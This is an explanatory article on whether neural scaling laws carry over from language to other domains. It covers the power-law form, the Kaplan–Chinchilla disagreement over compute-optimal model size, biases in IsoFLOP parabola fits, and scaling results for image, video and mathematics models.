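# Do neural scaling laws hold outside language, and what would that mean for forecasting AI?

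## What a scaling law says, and four ways it could carry over

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers find these laws by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their errors. AI companies use the curves to plan expensive training runs from the results of cheaper ones, and forecasters use them to estimate what future systems will be able to do. The best-known laws describe language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have also looked for similar laws in images, sound, proteins, games and robot control, but "similar" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

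### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. It reads and predicts data in units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In other domains, it may be one colour value of a pixel, a code for an image patch, or an amino acid in a protein. A tokenizer is the procedure that cuts raw data into tokens, and $D$ is the number of tokens used in training.

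Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, which is its average prediction error. For models that predict tokens, the usual measure is cross-entropy. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats if it spread probability evenly over a thousand candidates.

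Compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic steps in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as $C \approx 6ND$. For each token a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, hence six. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion training tokens therefore needs

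$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{9} \times (20.2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.21 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, and each count was within about 10 percent of the shortcut's estimate. The formula fixes only the product of $N$ and $D$, so the same compute budget could also train a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, or one with 100 million parameters on 202 billion tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

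### A power law plus a constant

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote the law in a general form:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The variable $x$ is whichever of $N$, $D$ or $C$ is growing, provided nothing else is limiting the model. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, the level that loss approaches with unlimited scale. It is usually interpreted as the randomness of the data, since even a perfect model of English could not predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The fit itself gives only a constant, and this interpretation of it assumes that an infinitely large model would learn the data perfectly.

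The remaining term is the reducible loss. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $x_0$ is the scale at which it equals one nat. On a plot with logarithmic axes, reducible loss against $x$ is a straight line with steepness $\alpha$.

Exponents in this field look tiny. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ for compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. To halve the reducible loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. Somewhat larger exponents change the economics completely:

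| Loss exponent for compute | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.20 | 63% | 32 times |
| 0.35 | 45% | about 7 times |

The constant also affects how much the total loss falls. If a model's loss is 3 nats and 2 of them are irreducible, cutting the reducible part by 11 percent lowers the total only to 2.89 nats.

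### How language became the baseline

Researchers found power-law learning curves in several domains before the famous language papers. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on successive subsets of the data, each roughly double the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. In all four domains, error fell as a power of the amount of data once the model had enough to do better than guess. The exponents varied widely: 0.066 for models that predict words, 0.128 for translation, about 0.30 for speech and 0.35 for the cross-entropy of image classifiers. Ten times the data would cut the error by 14 percent in the word models and by 55 percent in the image models.

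Within a domain, the slope hardly changed. Two quite different network designs for word prediction had nearly the same exponent, and changing the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, lowered the curve for character prediction by about 5 percent without making it much steeper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then modeled error as a joint function of model size and data size, for both images and text.

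Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and added compute as a variable. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly as each variable grew, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The network's proportions, such as the ratio of depth to width, made little difference.

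Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. This implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice with models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

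Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found a different split of compute between model size and data. Using three methods, they estimated an exponent of 0.46 to 0.50 for model size and 0.50 to 0.54 for data, so the two should grow about equally. They attributed the disagreement mainly to learning-rate schedules and to the small size of the earlier models. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher. The test compared only one pair of large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues listed the lack of other large runs as a limitation.

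Their fitted law for text has a separate term for each shortage:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Gopher, the formula adds 0.05 nats to the irreducible 1.69 for the limited number of parameters and 0.25 for the limited amount of text. For Chinchilla, it adds 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's larger training set lowers the predicted loss by 0.09 nats, three times as much as its smaller size raises it.

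The finding that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other groups that also found this, though one of them found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Developers now often deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer is cheap to run.

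A scaling law describes one method of building models, and methods change, so anyone who extrapolates the law over several years is assuming that the method will stay the same. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These rates combine the effects of bigger budgets and better methods, so they neither confirm nor refute a curve fitted to a single method.

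### Four claims under one name

Kaplan and colleagues guessed that their relations would hold for other generative models, but said they did not know which of them depended on the structure of language. "Scaling laws carry over" can mean that a new domain has the same form of curve, the same loss exponent, the same compute-optimal split, or the same link between loss and useful performance. The loss exponent can be the same only if the new curve is also a power law, but otherwise each claim can be true while the others are false.

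Of the four, the same form is the easiest to satisfy. Hestness and colleagues found it in four domains with very different slopes, and Henighan and colleagues found it again in images, video and mathematics problems. Finding it may not reveal much about the domain. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), scaling laws appeared when transformers learned to predict random walks on graphs, even though the data for that task need not have any power-law structure. The form does justify extrapolating within the new domain, once there have been enough training runs there to fit the constants. The cost of those runs is a real obstacle, since *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the laws are most valuable in new domains and hardest to fit there.

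If the exponent carried over as well, a forecaster could use the rate of improvement from text to predict progress in other domains. The results from 2017 count against this as a general rule. They also show that the exponent depends on how accuracy is measured, which makes comparisons difficult. For one set of image classifiers, it was 0.309 when only the model's top guess counted and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. *Meta-Scaling Laws* reports more success between similar kinds of data, with predicted exponents for data within 3 percent of the measured ones when going from general text to clinical notes and from clean physiological signals to noisy mortality data.

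Even for text, two exponents are comparable only if both fits treat the irreducible loss in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no constant for irreducible loss, so their exponent of 0.050 describes the whole loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible part alone. Most of the threefold difference comes from this difference in what the exponents measure. For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion tokens, the Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 2.58 nats, of which 0.89 is reducible. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, cuts the reducible part by 30 percent and the whole loss by 10 percent, close to the 11 percent implied by Kaplan's exponent. At Chinchilla's size, the formula predicts that the same increase would cut the whole loss by less than 4 percent, because so little of it is reducible.

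The split depends on something else again. Write the law for any domain as $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where $E$ is the irreducible loss, and hold $C = 6ND$ fixed. Loss is lowest where one percent more parameters and one percent more data would bring the same improvement, that is, where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. It follows that

$$N \propto C^{a}, \quad D \propto C^{b}, \quad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

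How fast the best model size grows with compute depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, while the reducible loss falls with compute at the power $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. For example, a domain with $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$ and one with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$ both have a loss exponent of 0.15, but the best model size grows as $C^{0.5}$ in the first and $C^{0.75}$ in the second. Doubling both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in either domain would double the loss exponent without changing how the best model size grows.

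Even if parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate in another domain, the best ratio there need not be 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the best ratio hardly changes with compute, but its value depends on $A$ and $B$. With both exponents at 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires $B$ to be about 2.85 times $A$. If $B$ were 5 times $A$, the best ratio would be close to 100. A token of text and a token of pixel colour also hold very different amounts of information, so there is little reason to expect 20 to reappear elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues trained only on text and code, and expected only "a similar trade-off" for other kinds of data.

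Forecasters most need to know how loss relates to useful performance, which the scaling curve doesn't show. Kaplan and colleagues raised this question for language in 2020, warning that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. The Chinchilla results were encouraging, since the model had lower loss than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Training after the prediction stage has since weakened the link. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pre-training, the long first stage on general data, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Models with similar pre-training losses can therefore differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026),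 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability.

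## How IsoFLOP curves find the best model size for a budget

Researchers who want to know whether the compute-optimal split carries over to a new domain have to measure it there. They often use IsoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size for models trained with the same compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) lists studies that applied the method to text, DNA, proteins, health records and video games, among other domains.

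### From training runs to an exponent

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets.
2. At each budget $C$, train models of different sizes. A model with $N$ parameters gets $D = C/(6N)$ tokens, so all the models at one budget cost the same.
3. Plot each model's final loss against $\log N$, fit a parabola to the points, and read off the size $N^*$ at its lowest point.
4. Plot $\log N^*$ against $\log C$ for all the budgets and fit a straight line. Its slope is the allocation exponent $a$, since $N^* \propto C^a$. The budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$, so $b = 1 - a$.

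Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Academic groups usually have to use smaller budgets. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five, the largest of which was $10^{20}$ FLOP. Training a single model of 231 million parameters at that budget took about 32 hours on eight Nvidia GB200 chips.

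The curve is U-shaped because, at a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer tokens. A very small model has plenty of data but too little capacity to learn from it, and a very large one runs out of compute after seeing too little data. The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to text puts numbers on both shortages. At $10^{19}$ FLOP it gives (in nats, rounded):

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with 1.69 irreducible |
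|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 33 billion | 0.98 | 0.46 | 3.13 |
| 100 million | 17 billion | 0.77 | 0.56 | 3.03 |
| 200 million | 8.3 billion | 0.61 | 0.69 | 2.99 |
| 400 million | 4.2 billion | 0.48 | 0.83 | 3.01 |
| 800 million | 2.1 billion | 0.38 | 1.01 | 3.08 |

Up to about 230 million parameters, the size column falls faster than the data column rises. Beyond that, the data column rises faster.

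A parabola fits this curve well only near the bottom. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the standard formula's predicted loss grows without limit as the model or dataset shrinks, whereas a real model's loss levels off at the value for guessing all tokens with equal probability, about 10.4 nats with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The formula also assumes that every training token is new. When data are so scarce that a model must reread them many times, large models overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones, and the best size stops growing with compute. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Bryant and Liu found that the best size was around 250,000 parameters with 60,000 training images. In domains with much less data than text, the right-hand side of the U can therefore rise because of overfitting, which the standard formula leaves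 out.

The location of the minimum also depends on the training method. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with diffusion models, which learn to recover text from a corrupted version. On the same dataset, the best size for their diffusion model was about 3.4 times smaller than for the ordinary model. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a smaller change, simplifying the training objective of one kind of diffusion model, also reduced its compute-optimal sizes. So if two domains have different minima, the cause may be the training method rather than the domains.

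### An example with three budgets

Suppose that a laboratory trains models at $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP and finds minima at 30 million, 100 million and 320 million parameters. (These numbers are invented.) With three evenly spaced budgets, the slope of the fitted line depends only on the two ends:

$$a = \frac{\log_{10}(320/30)}{2} \approx 0.51$$

Extending the line to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a best size of about 11 billion parameters.

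Now suppose the two end minima are each wrong by 20 percent, in opposite directions. If the true values are 36 million and 256 million, $a$ is 0.43 and the projected size is about 5 billion. If they are 24 million and 384 million, $a$ is 0.60 and the projected size is about 25 billion. Measurement errors of 20 percent lead to a fivefold range in the projection because the target budget is 1,000 times the largest one measured. The range of $a$ also includes both an even split and one that clearly favors larger models. Budgets spanning a factor of 10,000 instead of 100 would halve the error in $a$.

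A 20 percent error in the best model size is easy to make because the bottom of the U-shaped curve is so flat. Under the scaling law for text, a model 20 percent larger than the best size at $10^{19}$ FLOP has a loss only 0.002 nats higher. In their simulations, Czech and colleagues used noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05, based on the scatter of real IsoFLOP experiments around fitted curves. Fitting a parabola reduces the effect of noise by averaging over several models, but the difference in loss is still much smaller than the noise in any one run.

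Because the curve is flat near its minimum, choosing the wrong model size raises the loss only slightly. Under the Hoffmann formula, if a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP is too large or too small by a little over a factor of two, its loss is about 0.01 nats higher, which roughly 20 percent more compute would offset. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss of a large model fairly well with a poor estimate of $a$, but claims that $a$ is the same or different in two domains need much better data.

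### The frontier and the parametric fit

Hoffmann and colleagues called the IsoFLOP method Approach 2. Their Approach 1 uses whole training curves instead of final losses. They trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and plotted loss against compute throughout training. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run that had reached the lowest loss. They then fit power laws to the model sizes and token counts of these runs to estimate $a$ and $b$. This method gets many data points from each run, but neighboring points on a curve are far from independent.

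Approach 3 fits the whole surface $L(N,D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ to the final losses at once and calculates the best size from the constants. The condition for the minimum is the one given earlier, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},$$

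and hence $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A large $\beta$ means that more data quickly cures the shortage of data, so a growing budget should go mostly to parameters.

The three approaches gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and these small differences grow when extrapolated. For a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters, Approach 1 gives 21 trillion tokens and Approach 3 gives 94 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also refitted random subsets of their data and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results, which were 0.462 and 0.534 for the IsoFLOP method and 0.454 and 0.455 for the parametric fit. The second interval excludes the results of the other two methods, so it cannot reflect the real uncertainty.

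In *Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication attempt of 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the Chinchilla experiments and fitted the surface again. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the new constants:

$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The refitted surface gives an $a$ of 0.51, in line with the other two approaches. The recommended model size and token count change more than the exponent does. For the compute DeepMind used on Gopher, the original surface gives a best model of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 59 tokens per parameter. The refitted surface gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter, which is almost exactly the model Hoffmann and colleagues built.

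The exponent also depends on which runs are included. When Czech and colleagues fitted the surface to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below $10^{21}$ FLOP, they got an $a$ of 0.56 to 0.57. This may be partly because the relation between compute and best size is not quite a straight line. Hoffmann and colleagues saw it bend toward smaller models at high budgets, so a fit to the lower-compute runs should give a higher exponent. One set of experiments has produced values from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the fitting method and the choice of runs. If separate studies of two domains find exponents that differ by a similar amount, that is weak evidence that the domains differ.

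### Bias in the parabola

IsoFLOP estimates can be wrong even without noise. Czech and colleagues applied the method to noise-free losses generated from known formulas and compared its answers with the true ones. The method was exact when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal and the sampled sizes were centered on the true minimum, but biased otherwise.

The first bias arises because a parabola is symmetric, while the true U is symmetric only if $\alpha = \beta$. Otherwise, one side is steeper, which shifts the fitted parabola's minimum away from the true one. The shift grows with the range of model sizes sampled. With the Chinchilla exponents and sizes from one sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the method's token estimate was about 5 percent too low at $10^{24}$ FLOP. When $\alpha$ was three times $\beta$, it was 23 percent too low. The minimum shifts by the same factor at every budget, so this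 bias does not affect the estimate of $a$.

Badly centered samples can cause larger errors, and they occur because nobody knows where the minimum is before training the models. A constant offset again leaves $a$ unchanged. But if the sampled sizes are well centered at small budgets and drift away from the optimum at larger ones, the slope changes, and the error grows the further one extrapolates. Czech and colleagues saw signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

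For Llama 3, their parabola fit reproduced Meta's published exponent for data, 0.537. At the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of the largest Llama 3 model, it recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the surface to the same points. If the surface has the correct form, this split wasted 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The estimate comes from comparing two fits, and no second large model was trained to test it. Still, it shows again that a large error in the split between model size and tokens can waste only a small share of the compute.

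Removing points far to one side of the minimum, and budgets whose curves had no clear upward bend, eliminated most of the disagreement. If all the models at a budget are on one side of the U, the parabola's minimum is an extrapolation, and if the curve is nearly flat, noise determines where the minimum falls. Researchers differ in how strict they are about which minima to accept. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sorted 323 results into 18 groups of similar compute and found that $N^*$ grew as $C^{0.52}$ and $D^*$ as $C^{0.48}$. It accepted a minimum within a factor of five of the range of sizes in its group, so a minimum could lie well outside the sizes actually trained. Poorly resolved minima are also a weakness of a study of particle jets, discussed below.

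Fitting the surface directly avoids the bias of the parabola, and in simulations under ideal conditions it estimated the exponents with about an eighth of the variance. However, the fitting algorithm can stop at a poor solution. In a harder test with noise and drifting samples, the worst error in $a$ was 716 percent for parabolas, 296 percent for a surface fit from a single random starting point, and 44 percent for a surface fit with the precautions that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Czech and colleagues reduced it to 34 percent by searching over only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead of all five parameters, since ordinary least squares gives the best $E$, $A$ and $B$ for any given $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

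These biases matter more outside text. In simulations based on published fits, the parabola method wasted 8 percent of a Llama-sized compute budget for a model of audio and text, and 10 percent for one that combined several modalities. It wasted only 0.2 percent for loss surfaces like Llama 3's, because their exponents are more nearly equal. So a method that works well for text can produce a false difference in the best model size when researchers apply it to other data.

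### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Choosing a different curve cannot correct errors caused by badly set up training runs. The best-known example is the gap between two estimates of how the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly 0.50. Both groups studied text, so the domain cannot explain the gap.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually along a cosine curve, and a model reaches its best loss only when the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Partway through that schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would have been on a schedule that ended at that point, so short training looks worse than it is. Hoffmann and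 colleagues confirmed that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the training run clearly raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes $a$.

Pearce and Song had a different explanation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. Small and large models have the same vocabulary size, so these parameters make up much of a small model but almost nothing of a large one. In the Chinchilla models, they account for half the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute.

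To test the idea, they rewrote the Chinchilla law without embedding parameters and used it to generate training curves for 20 simulated models over the same range of sizes as Kaplan and colleagues. The apparent exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with those from the replication. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Once they had tuned the learning rate, changing its schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49.

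Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at a larger scale, with over 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They closely matched Kaplan's setup on two collections of web text and then corrected it in stages:

| Stage | $a$ on RefinedWeb | $a$ on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
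| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and ignoring it understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90 percent. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of a full run for some small models. Those models needed extra data to finish warm-up, which made the best number of tokens look high at small budgets and slow to grow as budgets increased. The tuning mattered because Kaplan's batches, the groups of examples behind each update, contained about half a million tokens, so the best small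 models got only a few hundred updates.

The two explanations differ partly because they account for different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues found a raw exponent of 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song explained the corrected figure, and parameter counting is nearly enough to do that. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure, so they had more to explain. When they kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter counting and warm-up, they got 0.717, close to Kaplan's corrected value. Parameter counting is the largest single cause in both accounts. Porian and colleagues provide stronger evidence on warm-up and tuning because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's.

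Both groups reject the learning-rate schedule as the main cause. Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of about 0.50 without any decay. They found that the schedule still matters for the loss and that its benefit grew with compute, so a study can correctly estimate how to split compute between model size and data but still get the loss curve wrong.

All three faults that Porian and colleagues identified have less effect as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the optimizer settings matter less. The faults distort small studies the most, and these are often all a new domain has. In the best-known early comparison across domains, Henighan and colleagues found exponents for model size close to Kaplan's 0.73 in images, video and other data, but Porian and colleagues note that the study had the same problems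 with compute counting and long warm-up. Its agreement with Kaplan's text results may come from shared errors as much as from a shared law.

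## Images, video and sound, alone and trained with text

In 2020 Henighan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, took the kind of transformer that Kaplan and colleagues had scaled on text and trained it on other data. The image, video and mathematics models were essentially the same network reading sequences of different lengths, and every model learned by predicting the next token. The training data were:

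- about 100 million web images, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. Each value was one token, so an image came to 192, 768 or 3,072 tokens
- the same images at 64×64 pixels, which a separate network had compressed into 256 or 1,024 codes
- about 100 hours of web video, in clips of 16 frames with 256 codes per frame
- 32×32 images with their captions, in either order
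- computer-generated problems in algebra, calculus, probability and other topics, spelled out character by character. Only the characters of the answer counted toward the loss.

### One network design in several domains

In each of these domains, a power law plus a constant fitted the loss well as compute grew. The text fit uses earlier results, and no meaningful constant could be found for it, so the exponent in the last row describes the whole loss.

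| Data | Loss exponent for compute | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | Growth exponent of the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 | 0.19 | 65% | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 | 0.16 | 69% | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 | 0.10 | 79% | 0.65 |
| Images, 64×64, as 1,024 codes | 0.12 | 76% | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.14 | 72% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 68% | 0.69 |
| Text | 0.048 | 90% of the whole loss | 0.73 |

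The first three rows describe the same images at different resolutions, yet the loss exponent falls by almost half from the first to the third, so a forecaster can't use a single exponent for all images. Extrapolated far enough, the fits imply that getting within one nat per image of the irreducible loss takes about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 8×8 pixels and about $2 \times 10^{46}$ at 32×32. Models with around a billion parameters already came within a few nats of the irreducible loss for the 8×8 images, which was 602 nats per image.

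The mathematics results suggest that the fitted constant may reflect more than randomness in the data. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a perfect model would have a loss of zero. But the fits gave a constant of 0.14 nats per token when compute grew and 0.28 when model size grew. The test problems were harder than the training problems, so the constant probably includes the models' failure to generalize beyond them. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the test problems.

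Some patterns found in text did not hold for other kinds of data. The best language models were about 100 times as wide as they were deep, while image and mathematics models did best at a ratio of 10 or less. In text, the loss falls as a power law with a token's position in the document, and video showed the same pattern from frame to frame. In images, the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the center of the picture, where the main object often is.

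Henighan and colleagues were most surprised by the last column of the table, which shows that the best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.7}$ in every case, and the amount of data therefore only as $C^{0.3}$. They also noticed that, with data growing so slowly, the fitted curve for compute eventually drops below the fitted curve for data, which would mean that a model had reached a lower loss than its amount of data allows. At least one of the trends had to break before that point, and they suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

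### Raw pixels measured again

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind revisited the question with the IsoFLOP method. Their models also predicted images pixel by pixel, but treated each pixel as one token instead of three. They trained 105 models, 35 at each of three resolutions, on a dataset of 300 million images. The basic designs had 10 million to 449 million parameters, and variants halved or doubled the depth, width or both. Compute budgets reached $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP at 32×32 pixels and $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ at 64×64.

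At 32×32, the best model size grew as $C^{0.55}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.45}$, much closer to an even split than the 2020 result. The best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, against about 20 for text. At $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a ratio of 400 means a model with about 170 million parameters trained on 68 billion pixels, or 67 million images. With the same budget and a ratio of 20, a text model would have about 760 million parameters and be trained on 15 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a single pixel conveys. A brown pixel could belong to almost anything, while the word "cat" brings to mind an animal with fur and whiskers.

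Despite their different exponents, the old and new results nearly agree at $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, where the 2020 formula for 32×32 images gives a best size of about 180 million parameters. They differ more when extrapolated to larger compute budgets. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the old exponent of 0.65 gives a best size of about 90 billion parameters, while the new exponent gives about 33 billion.

Yan and colleagues attribute the older, steeper growth to how Henighan and colleagues collected their losses. Henighan's team took losses from many points during long training runs instead of training a separate model for each length. At a small budget, a large model has seen few tokens and its learning rate is still high, so its loss is inflated more than a small model's and the small model looks best. At large budgets, the models are closer to the end of their learning-rate schedules, so their losses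 are less inflated. The estimated best size therefore starts too low and grows too fast as the budget increases.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the same explanation for text, but the schedule proved to be a small cause there. A large cause was that the last layer's compute had not been counted. That layer should matter much less in pixel models, since it covers 256 color values instead of tens of thousands of word pieces. The long warm-up and poorly tuned small models are other likely causes in pixel models. Yan and colleagues changed the data, the tokens and details of the network along with the method, so their experiments cannot separate these causes.

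The new exponent is also uncertain. Yan and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all their models, although tuning such settings to each model size had noticeably lowered the exponent for text. Their result also depended on which runs they included. When they judged models at 32×32 by classification accuracy, the exponent for model size was 0.56 in an analysis with four basic designs and 0.53 in one with five. A value of 0.55 is therefore compatible with an even split.

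### Resolution changes the split

Losses per pixel are hard to compare across resolutions, because neighboring pixels are more alike in a detailed image and so easier to predict. Yan and colleagues compared resolutions with two tests instead. In the first, they froze the trained model and measured how well a simple classifier could name the object in a picture from the model's internal features. In the second, they gave the model the top half of a picture and measured how closely its completions resembled real images. The growth exponents for the best model size were:

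| Resolution | Judged by classification | Judged by image completion |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 32×32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 64×64 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Both columns rise with resolution. Judged by the classification test, the best use of ten times the compute at 64×64 pixels is to train a model 4.6 times as large on 2.2 times as many images. Yan and colleagues suggest that a detailed image contains everything in its smaller versions and more, so the model learns more from each image and the need for additional images grows more slowly. The columns also differ because the best split between model size and number of images depends on the task.

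The fixed batch size may have contributed to the trend. Every batch contained 512 images, so a batch at 64×64 had 16 times as many pixels as one at 16×16, and models trained at the higher resolution updated their parameters less often per pixel. The 2020 exponents, which came from losses, showed no steady trend with resolution. Still, the trend appears in two different tests, and it has no counterpart in text, which has no resolution to vary.

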